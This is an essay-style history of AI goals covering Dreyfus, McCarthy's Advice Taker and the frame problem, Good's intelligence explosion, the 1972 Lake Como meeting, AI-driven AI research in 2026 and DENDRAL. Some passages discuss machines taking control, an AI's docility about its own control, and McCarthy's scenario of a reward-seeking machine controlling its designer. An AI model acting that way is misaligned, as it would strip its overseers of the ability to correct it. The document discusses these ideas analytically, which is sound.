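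Small successes are evidence of progress toward a goal only if the same method can cover the remaining distance. Dreyfus thought it could not, because people avoid the combinatorial explosion by some means other than faster or cleverer search. In one of Simon's records, a chess player thinking aloud begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and only then starts to work through moves. Dreyfus called the working-through "counting out" and the noticing "zeroing in", and argued that zeroing in relies on a vague awareness of the whole board. Computers could count out, but nobody had shown that zeroing in was also counting out, done rapidly and unconsciously.

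Newell and Simon compared GPS's steps with a student's remarks on a logic problem, and at one point the student went back to correct an earlier step. They admitted that this implied a mechanism GPS lacked, and expected to supply it by giving GPS a little hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus replied that a solver would have to know which past step was worth re-examining, since rechecking every step each time would overwhelm it. He made the same complaint about an attempt to let GPS plan, in which the programmers had sorted the twelve rules of logic into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. He argued that a program that had to make that distinction for itself would need another program to tell it what is essential, and so on without end.

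He also argued that everyday problems have no fixed list of relevant facts. Someone who bets on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its record and the jockey. But a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, or the horse's allergy to goldenrod, might decide the race. A machine could never finish examining every such possibility, and if it left them out it would sometimes miss what a person would catch.

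*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) was the angriest reply. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus's facts about chess were also out of date, since a program had beaten him while the paper was in press. Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He wrote that early aviators built whole aeroplanes, whereas the people who later solved the problems of supersonic flight could not have built one alone, and that an outsider might mistake such specialised work for a halt. His best argument was that even if the tasks had been too much for the "puny machines" of the 1950s, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them, a possibility Dreyfus had never considered.

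Losing at chess embarrassed Dreyfus but did not refute the argument about the search tree, because a program may get better at counting out and still be unable to zero in. Deep Blue later showed how far counting out could go, and the later history of chess does refute his claim that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not.

Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, concluded after reading the 1965 paper that it was largely correct about the methods of its day, for roughly the right reasons. That is a fair verdict on GPS, whose methods never developed into anything like general intelligence. Dreyfus was much less accurate in his larger conclusion that real progress would need a different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only example. Engineers made that progress with neural networks running on digital computers. AlphaZero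 examined about a thousandth as many positions a second as the program it beat, because its network had learned which moves deserved attention, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in. In his lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) rated neural networks better than people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. That rating was generous to machine translation, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have since made the exception for problem solving doubtful.

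The argument about the horse race depends on a premise that Dreyfus shared with the people he criticised, that a computer can use a fact only if somebody has supplied it explicitly or written a routine for finding it. Given that premise, trying to list the facts is hopeless. But a language model can identify a feud between jockey and owner as possibly relevant, although nobody listed feuds for it, because it was trained on a lot of text in which people treat such things as relevant.

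Papert was right that size mattered and that one method's failure is little evidence about the next, but he was wrong to see the programs of 1968 as early steps toward today's systems. Shannon had come nearer in 1961, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a machine in which no single component has a simple job of its own and groups of components work together, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1969, the year of Ernst and Newell's book, Minsky and Papert published a mathematical study of what the simplest neural networks cannot do. Funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

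## McCarthy's Advice Taker, 1958: common sense as the missing part

GPS could work on a new kind of problem only after someone who knew the program in detail had translated the problem for it. In late 1958 McCarthy proposed a program that would improve when people told it things. He presented the idea at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing had designed the ACE. McCarthy's own reprint gives the month as December, but a progress report he wrote with Minsky at MIT dates the meeting to 24–27 November.

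Programs of the time could already prove theorems in logic. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, pointed out that nobody had written one that could do the simple verbal reasoning that almost any person can do. He called his proposed program the Advice Taker and planned to design it with Minsky.

### Telling instead of programming

McCarthy's "ultimate objective" was to make programs that learn from experience as well as people do. Samuel's checkers program already learned a little. It adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and it stored lost games and varied its play when the same position came up again. But Samuel had foreseen and programmed both kinds of change. No program could have discovered a principle as abstract as "the opposition", which concerns who will have to give way when the pieces face each other.

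McCarthy thought it unpromising to have a machine learn by trying random changes to its own program, even though this could in principle produce any behaviour. Hardly any random programs do anything interesting, he argued, and an interesting change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. He compared the method to breeding animals by mutating their blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. He wanted a machine that reasoned in sentences, because language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. To learn something, he wrote, a program "must first be capable of being told it".

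Programmers instruct computers mostly by giving orders, while people instruct one another mainly by describing the situation and adding an order or two. A babysitter who hears that the child is allergic to nuts will check the biscuits and refuse the neighbour's cake without being asked. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out orders faster and needs no prior knowledge to follow them. But descriptions draw on what the listener already knows, and they can come in almost any sequence, which leaves room for afterthoughts. The person giving the advice would need to know little or nothing about how the program works. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

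McCarthy's plan differed from building one skill at a time. The checkers knowledge in Samuel's program could not be used for anything else, and only a programmer could change the Logic Theorist's heuristics, because they were part of its code. The Advice Taker would store both facts and heuristics as sentences in a formal language, so it could use a fact about cars in any errand that involved a car.

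### Getting to the airport

McCarthy's example was a person who is sitting at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The car is at home too. He wrote the premises in logical notation, such as "at(I, desk)". In words they are:

| | Premise |
|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller is at the desk |
| 2 | The desk is at home |
| 3 | The car is at home |
| 4 | Home is in the county |
| 5 | The airport is in the county |
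| 6 | If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third |
| 7 | Within a walkable place, the traveller can walk from where he is to any other spot |
| 8 | Within a drivable place, the traveller can drive from one spot to any other, if the car is at the starting point and he is at the car |
| 9 | Home is walkable |
| 10 | The county is drivable |
| 11 | Once the traveller has gone somewhere, he is there |
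| 12 | The traveller wants to be at the airport |
| 13 | If a situation allows an action, and the action brings about a result, then the traveller can achieve that result from that situation |
| 14 | If one action leads to a situation from which a second action achieves a result, then doing both achieves it |
| 15 | If the traveller is in a situation from which two actions in turn would achieve something he wants, he should do the first of them |

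(McCarthy counted sixteen, which is right if premise 6 becomes two more abstract statements, an alternative he offered.) The program would then deduce the following:

1. From the desk, the traveller can walk to the car (premises 2, 3, 7 and 9).
2. From the car, he can drive from home to the airport (3, 4, 5, 8 and 10).
3. After the walk he will be at the car (11).
4. After the drive he will be at the airport (11).
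5. So from the desk he can get to the car by walking (steps 1 and 3, with premise 13).
6. From the car he can get to the airport by driving (steps 2 and 4, with premise 13).
7. From the desk he can get to the airport by walking and then driving (steps 5 and 6, with premise 14).
8. "Walk from the desk to the car" (step 7, with premises 1, 12 and 15).

The last line is an order, which the program obeys.

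The eight deductions were easy. The hard part was finding their premises among everything the program knew, and McCarthy wrote that any intelligence the Advice Taker had would lie in that search. He imagined it would file facts under headings and search from the particular to the general. It would look first under "wanting to be at the airport" and probably find nothing. It would then find the rules about walking and driving under "wanting to be somewhere", and premises 13 to 15 under "wanting something". He left the details to a later paper.

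To avoid cheating, McCarthy also required every premise, apart from the goal and the starting place, to be something that a machine as good as people at getting around would already know. This ruled out premises such as "it is possible to drive from home to the airport", because a county with a thousand known places has about half a million pairs of places, and nobody remembers a separate fact about each pair.

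### Bar-Hillel's objection

The printed record, *Discussion of the Paper*, opens with the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He first objected to premise 6, arguing that if "at" means being close to something, a chain of neighbours would put everything close to everything else. McCarthy answered that he meant only the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. The eight steps remain valid without premise 6.

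Bar-Hillel's other complaints were more serious. The example ignored the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car, as well as the possibility that it might be cheaper to take a taxi or wiser to cancel the flight. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complicated. Even if a machine had millions of facts in its memory, he did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones, which people often fail to do.

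Oliver Selfridge, another early AI researcher, thought the test of the project was whether McCarthy could keep changing the program until it worked, which nobody yet knew. When Bar-Hillel pressed him, Selfridge said of McCarthy, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

McCarthy replied that he had chosen the example to study a kind of reasoning, not as a practical plan for catching a plane. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model. As he saw it, he and his critic disagreed about whether the simple example already contained all the conceptual difficulties. McCarthy believed it did, and that anyone who solved them there could easily add the complications.

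Some forty years after proposing the Advice Taker, McCarthy recalled in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that he had "advertised" that it would state its heuristics as sentences. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to get a start on the problem since. Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the relevant facts was far harder than deducing things from them.

### The frame problem

Premise 11 has a flaw that nobody raised at the meeting. It moves the traveller to the airport but leaves the car at home. After the drive, the program would still list both "the car is at home" and "the traveller is at the desk", because the 1958 notation had no way to show when a fact was true.

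McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, fixed this by attaching each changeable fact to a situation, a sort of snapshot of the world. An action leads from one situation to the next. (This is the Pat Hayes who later rejected the human standard as a goal.) With situations in place, they found a new difficulty when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another.

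The caller looks up the number in the phone book and then dials it. The premises are that the other person is at home, that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, that a caller who looks up a number then knows it, and that a caller with a telephone who dials the number of someone at home starts a conversation. These premises don't prove that the plan leads to a conversation, because looking up the number creates a new situation, and no premise establishes that the caller still has a telephone in it or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both to the rule about phone books.

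The frame problem is that a logical program needs a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. For example, it needs a statement that reading a phone book doesn't make the telephone vanish, which a person would never think of saying. With n actions and m changeable facts, the program could need m × n such statements, so one that knew 100 actions and 1,000 facts might need 100,000.

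McCarthy and Hayes's main suggestion was to list what each action changes and let the program presume that everything else stays the same. But presumptions sometimes fail, and ordinary logic does not let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways the telephone call could go wrong, among them that the phone book page was missing or that the caller was blind, and said the list could be extended indefinitely. They proposed, very tentatively, a rule that dialling would "normally" lead to a conversation unless the program knew of something to the contrary. From the late 1970s McCarthy and others developed logics in which a program can conclude that a bird can fly and withdraw the conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin.

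These logics made much progress on the narrow problem of stating what doesn't change. They helped much less with the wider problem of knowing which facts are relevant. Bar-Hillel had raised that problem in 1958, and Dreyfus raised it again with the horse race example.

### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy held to the goal of general intelligence for the rest of his life, and defended it against Lighthill in the 1970s. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* he complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI in ways that left the hardest part to humans. Most programs worked on problems where a person had decided beforehand what might matter, a limit that nobody sets in ordinary life.

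McCarthy illustrated the need for common sense with an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. An examiner marking these answers needs to know about gravity, sunlight and how people behave, and no one could write out in advance all the knowledge the job might require.

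McCarthy also wanted programs to take in new facts without starting again, which he called elaboration tolerance. He collected about 25 variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which GPS had solved in its standard form. In one of them, a missionary can walk on water. A person adjusts to this at once, but GPS could not. He also wanted programs to be able to examine their own thinking and reason with vague concepts. For example, nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Hillary and Tenzing certainly climbed it.

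Of the early researchers, McCarthy made the clearest claim that one ability, common sense, was the hardest to automate. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still called it the area where AI was farthest from human level, and described the Cyc project's large collection of everyday facts as "spotty". He observed that programs had some abilities of teenagers but lacked some abilities of two-year-olds.

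In the slides of a talk, McCarthy (2004) declined to say when human-level AI would arrive: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He gave no date because the goal needed new fundamental ideas, and nobody can schedule those. He also asked whether a thousandfold increase in computer speed, more facts of the Cyc kind or bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered "No." Refusing to give a date was sensible, and looks better than Simon's forecasts. His "No" looks less accurate now, because although language models did need new ideas about network design, much of their ability came from making the networks bigger and training them on more text. In 2007 he still held the Dartmouth proposal's view that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, and thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough.

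### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy thought a narrow problem was worth studying if it taught researchers something about how intelligence works. He liked a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a comparison to the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is small and multiplies quickly.

By that standard computer chess disappointed him. Weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he reviewed a book on the subject for *Science* in *AI as Sport* (1997). He wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for races, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Early chess programs had ignored unpromising moves, as people do. Around 1969 programmers dropped this approach because examining every move won more games. They also abandoned a method from an early Soviet program, which used the fact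 that a move that failed in one position would probably fail in a similar one. McCarthy also wanted programs that could split a board into regions and analyse each separately. He argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play nearly as well as before, but the programs would play badly. He proposed a tournament that strictly limited the amount of computing.

The complaint was fair about Deep Blue, which taught researchers little they could use elsewhere. McCarthy's test case was Go. He thought programs needed to split up the board, and in 2007 he called their poor play a "scandalous weakness". In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Nobody had programmed it to divide the board. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself. This was the kind of new idea McCarthy had asked for, though it came from people who were trying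 to win.

### Common sense from text

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes considered and rejected the theory that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue. They argued that a machine would first have to turn its experience into a sequence, which was harder than the prediction itself. They also argued that someone who correctly predicts the course of a football match predicts that one team will tire, not each flicker of light and shadow. Both points hold for raw experience. But text is a sequence that people have already made from their experience, and it describes events at about the level of a team tiring. Language models acquired everyday knowledge while learning to continue text.

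The best-documented example is a test that Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher in the logical tradition, proposed in 2011 and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each question is a pair of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", it means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader seems to need to know something about trophies and suitcases. Guessing would get half the answers right. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, a 2023 paper, reports that the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later a language model with extra training on such questions scored 90.1%, about as well as people. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, described this as a defeat for the test. Programs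 had passed it, but few experts thought this showed they had common sense.

Chat assistants now do what McCarthy wanted the Advice Taker to do for its user. Someone who knows nothing about the program can tell it in plain sentences that the flight is earlier or the car is at the garage, and it will usually change the plan sensibly. McCarthy expected that a program would have to be able to take advice before it could learn, but these models had to learn an enormous amount before anyone could tell them anything. McCarthy and Hayes also warned that a program whose designers did not understand its intelligence might get out of control. They were thinking of simulated evolution, but the worry applies to large neural networks as well.

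The remaining failures can resemble the airport example. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four advised walking, even though he needed to bring the car. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that when a company put much the same question to 53 models, most said to walk, although the leading models score nearly as well as people on most standard tests of common sense. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the distance given in the question. The need to bring the car is unstated, so the models answer as if the user had asked about the distance.

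Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 said to drive in all 100 trials when it was given the question with a short set of instructions for reasoning in steps. When the same instructions were placed inside longer prompts of the kind that companies use in their products, it said so in none of 20 trials with one prompt and in 6 of 20 with another. The model could work out that the car had to be there, but whether it did so depended on the rest of the prompt. Bar-Hillel's question about picking out the relevant facts therefore applies even to a machine that has the facts. One trick question put to one model, which Anthropic has since improved on, can't establish how common such lapses are, but the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists erratic answers to slightly different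 versions of a problem among the main kinds of failure.

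## Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965: machine design as the last task

McCarthy considered common sense the ability machines most lacked. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on the German naval codes, focused on the ability to design machines, because a machine good at that could make its own successors.

Good gave an early version of the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined that somebody would design a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Good did not know whether this would lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race,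 and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Turing had already said in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012), but Good added the mechanism of machines designing better machines.

### The argument in steps

Good set out the full argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It has five steps:

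1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

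Good's ultraintelligent machine is the clearest early case of a general goal that includes every other task. The Dartmouth proposal had listed seven problems, and Simon and Newell had expected machines to improve rapidly until they could handle the full range of problems that people tackle. Good defined his machine as better than any person at every intellectual activity, a standard far above human-level AI.

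Good's definition does not specify the order in which machines will learn the tasks. He argues that machine design is the last task for people, who can stop inventing once a machine designs machines better than they do, but it need not be the last task that machines learn. Steps 3 and 4 use only the machine's skill at design, so a task-specific program that designed machines superbly but could not hold a conversation might also start the intelligence explosion, and its successors might learn conversation later.

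People who quote Good usually leave out the condition in step 5, according to an extract on Gizmodo from a book by the journalist James Barrat. The condition is odd because if the machine is docile enough to give honest advice about controlling it, people already have much of the control they need, and if it isn't, they can't trust the advice. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile.

Barrat says that people also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

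### From better design to rapid improvement

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than people do. That doesn't guarantee that it can design one better than itself. But people will already have built the first one, so a much better designer could probably improve on it, unless people had happened to reach the best possible design. Step 3 is therefore fairly safe.

Step 4 is weaker, because an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If the first machine needs a year to design a successor twice as good as itself, several things could happen next.

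| Later successors | Result |
|---|---|
| Each takes a year, and each gain is half the one before (100%, 50%, 25% and so on) | No machine is ever five times as good as the first |
| Each takes a year and is twice as good as the one before | The machines are about 1,000 times as good after ten years |
| Each is twice as good and takes half as long | The doublings all come within two years, until some physical limit stops them |

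Good's premises are compatible with every row. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, starts from Good's paragraph and asks about returns, meaning how much extra ability a machine gains by using its present ability to improve itself. This is an improvement on Good's "unquestionably" because people can try to measure those returns.

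Good considered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that it could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that for twice the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this figure, but his answer still works if the cost is ten times as high, because an ultraintelligent machine could design others and a person of ordinary ability could not.

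Good did not consider the objection that machine design is only partly intellectual. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the new machine to be built and tested. If thinking takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, even instant thinking only doubles the speed. A better designer might need fewer experiments or use existing hardware better, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone how much this would help.

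Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people still do most of the work credited to AI. They choose the training data, the number and type of network layers, the training task and the measures of progress, and the machine only adjusts the network's values. Roitblat also argues that current models can't find a new way of looking at a problem unless someone has already published it. Mathematical results from 2026 refute this, including the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. The point about who makes the choices is stronger, because choosing what to try is a large part of designing a machine. It is a reason not to call the models of 2025 autonomous, but it gives little reason to think that later models can't make the same choices.

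### A neural network worth a megakeynes

Most of Good's paper is about how the machine might work. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, because the brain gets its power from billions of nerve cells working at the same time. Computers would probably be about a million times faster than a nerve cell, but he doubted that this would make up for doing one thing at a time, so he thought the machine would have to be "ultraparallel". He suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and strengthening the connection between two neurons by tuning them more closely.

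Good adapted an idea from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb to explain memory and meaning. Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of nerve cells that fire together because experience has strengthened the connections among them. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active for some seconds after the whole assembly has stopped and make related assemblies more likely to fire. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence consists of the subassemblies it leaves active, which affect what the hearer thinks next.

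Good argued that a brain stores meanings because this saves space. If people could put every idea in a hundred different ways, a brain that stored the wordings separately would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good thought people could build the machine without first solving the problems of meaning. The network would learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does, provided that its designers had chosen the right settings. It would need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

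Good guessed much of this correctly. The strongest systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that run on chips doing thousands of calculations at once, and they learned language first. Nobody used the radio transmitters he suggested, and engineers built these systems without a theory of how the brain stores meaning.

Good also saw value in narrow programs such as chess programs, which he thought shed light on AI without being too difficult to write. But he noticed that a machine might beat a grandmaster with a trap it had stored in advance, which would be a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the back-row pieces before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so that a program could not rely on memorised openings.

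The economic part of the paper is half a joke. The economist Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought that simulating a whole human brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but that no one was likely to provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. If the machine is worth a megakeynes, spending a millikeynes on it breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But if the machine might do as much harm as good, the same arithmetic can justify spending the money to prevent it.

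### Good's forecasts

In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between about 1972 and 1988. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

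Good's reasons were that electronic parts would soon be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells, that designers can choose intelligently while evolution is blind and wasteful, and that programs had already had some limited success. He also expected people and computers working closely together to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. These are mostly reasons to think the machine is possible, and few of them bear on when it would be built. No machine met his definition in 2000, and none does in December 2026, although AI now outperforms most people at many of the activities the definition covers.

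Good also predicted in 1958 that the change would be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a "critical size", so people would have only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued work on ordinary computers because it would lengthen that time and let people adapt. He was too pessimistic, since neural networks were useful for years before they could do much to design other networks.

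### Too early to act: Lake Como, 1972

Good thought that these questions were urgent. Ten men met to discuss them at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy from 11 to 15 June 1972, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran AI research at Edinburgh and had been a wartime codebreaker with Good, organised the meeting and included Good's paper among its texts. McCarthy came, although a later history says he refused to. Nearly all the others were computer researchers from universities and companies. The exception was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director remarked that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

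The group worried about machines of roughly human ability, and its list of dangers has aged well:

- People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems.
- Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- The technology might help "political megalomaniacs", or let a democratic government become tyrannical through better means of detection, persuasion and coercion.
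- Countries might compete ruthlessly with one another in machine intelligence.

For most of these problems the group proposed technical remedies, such as research on programs that understand other programs, though it also suggested that the state might monitor access to large databases. In its signed conclusion, the group proposed no action. It concluded that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. Michie later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, without success.

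Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous", because the same men readily forecast the future when it suited them. Michie had a motive to stress benefits, since he knew that a government-backed review was about to threaten his funding. The charge fits McCarthy less well, because he worked at Stanford, which the review did not cover, and had set out his reasons in a letter to Michie on 21 April, seven weeks before the meeting.

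He wrote that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that they would need fundamental discoveries and might take five hundred years or only five. Muehlhauser found no such statement by McCarthy or Minsky until several years later. Policy could wait, because people who understood AI well enough to produce it would know much more about its consequences. They could also ask the intelligent system what each policy would lead to. McCarthy doubted that the conference would be useful and warned that "we may just waste each other's time".

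The plan to ask the machine has the same flaw as Good's condition, because it is safe only if people already control the machine. It also fits badly with McCarthy's view, in the same letter, that machines would not be people's equal partners for long. He thought a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". If he was right, anyone who waits for such a machine before making policy has only a few years to make it.

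McCarthy saw a danger in building a system that improved itself in ways its makers did not understand. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He considered the work of 1972 too primitive to be dangerous, and preferred to base programs on an understanding of intelligence. AI has since developed by the route he distrusted, with engineers training models partly by reward and understanding only a little of what goes on inside them.

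### AI research by AI in late 2026

Machines now do part of the work in Good's second step. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code, and said in February 2026 that this had come true at his company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's notes *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because deciding which program to write is usually harder.

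A better measure appeared on 5 November, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores for the company's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but said that figure was very uncertain. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the progress, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful.

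In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. But if half of a company's work went 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, so the two figures are closer than they look.

People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Good's loop is therefore running, but people are still part of it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is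 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, without people, less than a year away. One doubling of speed is too little evidence for that, since it fits every row of the table above.

Some of the people involved now want to act, unlike the men at Lake Como. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, and President Trump opposed it.

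Forecasters disagree about how far the loop will go. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind in an essay of 13 November, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. In *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, Buntz quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months". Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. His forecast adds dates to Good's argument and puts machine design well before the other tasks.

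Ege Erdil, a researcher who used to work at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, has argued that AGI will take much longer. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and a colleague said they expected it to take another three decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* similarly forecasts 30 to 35 years or more before AI drives substantial economic growth, and attributes Erdil's caution to his belief that acting independently in the world may be a much harder problem than specialised intelligence.

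Mathematics is weak evidence on that point, because a proof can be checked in minutes and needs no laboratory. AI research falls between mathematics and ordinary work, since a new model is easy to test but expensive to train. Even if machines soon do all AI research, Good's conclusion that people would no longer have to work might take much longer to come true. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk in Seoul, that self-improvement should be taken seriously but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job.

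## DENDRAL and the expert systems, 1965–1990: the case for narrow programs

In 1965, the year Good published his idea of a machine that would outdo people at everything, a group at Stanford University began a program for a single task in chemistry. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses from evidence, and was looking for a more realistic task than puzzles and games. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist with a Nobel Prize, suggested working out the structure of molecules. Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, and wanted a way to identify compounds there that nobody had catalogued on Earth. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a history by members of the project, traces the program's name to "dendritic algorithm", Lederberg's method for listing every way to join a given set of atoms.

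### From fragments to a structure

Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined. Butyl alcohol and the anaesthetic ether, for example, both have four carbon atoms, ten hydrogens and one oxygen, and there are five other ways to join the same atoms. To tell such molecules apart, chemists use a mass spectrometer. It breaks the molecules in a sample into pieces by firing electrons at them, then sorts the charged pieces by mass. The chemist gets a list of the masses and their abundances and has to work out which molecule would break up that way.

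DENDRAL did this in three stages:

1. **Plan.** Rules taken from chemists pick out telltale patterns in the spectrum and turn them into constraints, such as a group of atoms that the molecule must contain.
2. **Generate.** Lederberg's method lists every structure that meets the constraints, each exactly once.
3. **Test.** A theory of how molecules break up predicts a spectrum for each candidate. The program compares the predictions with the real spectrum, discards bad matches and ranks the rest.

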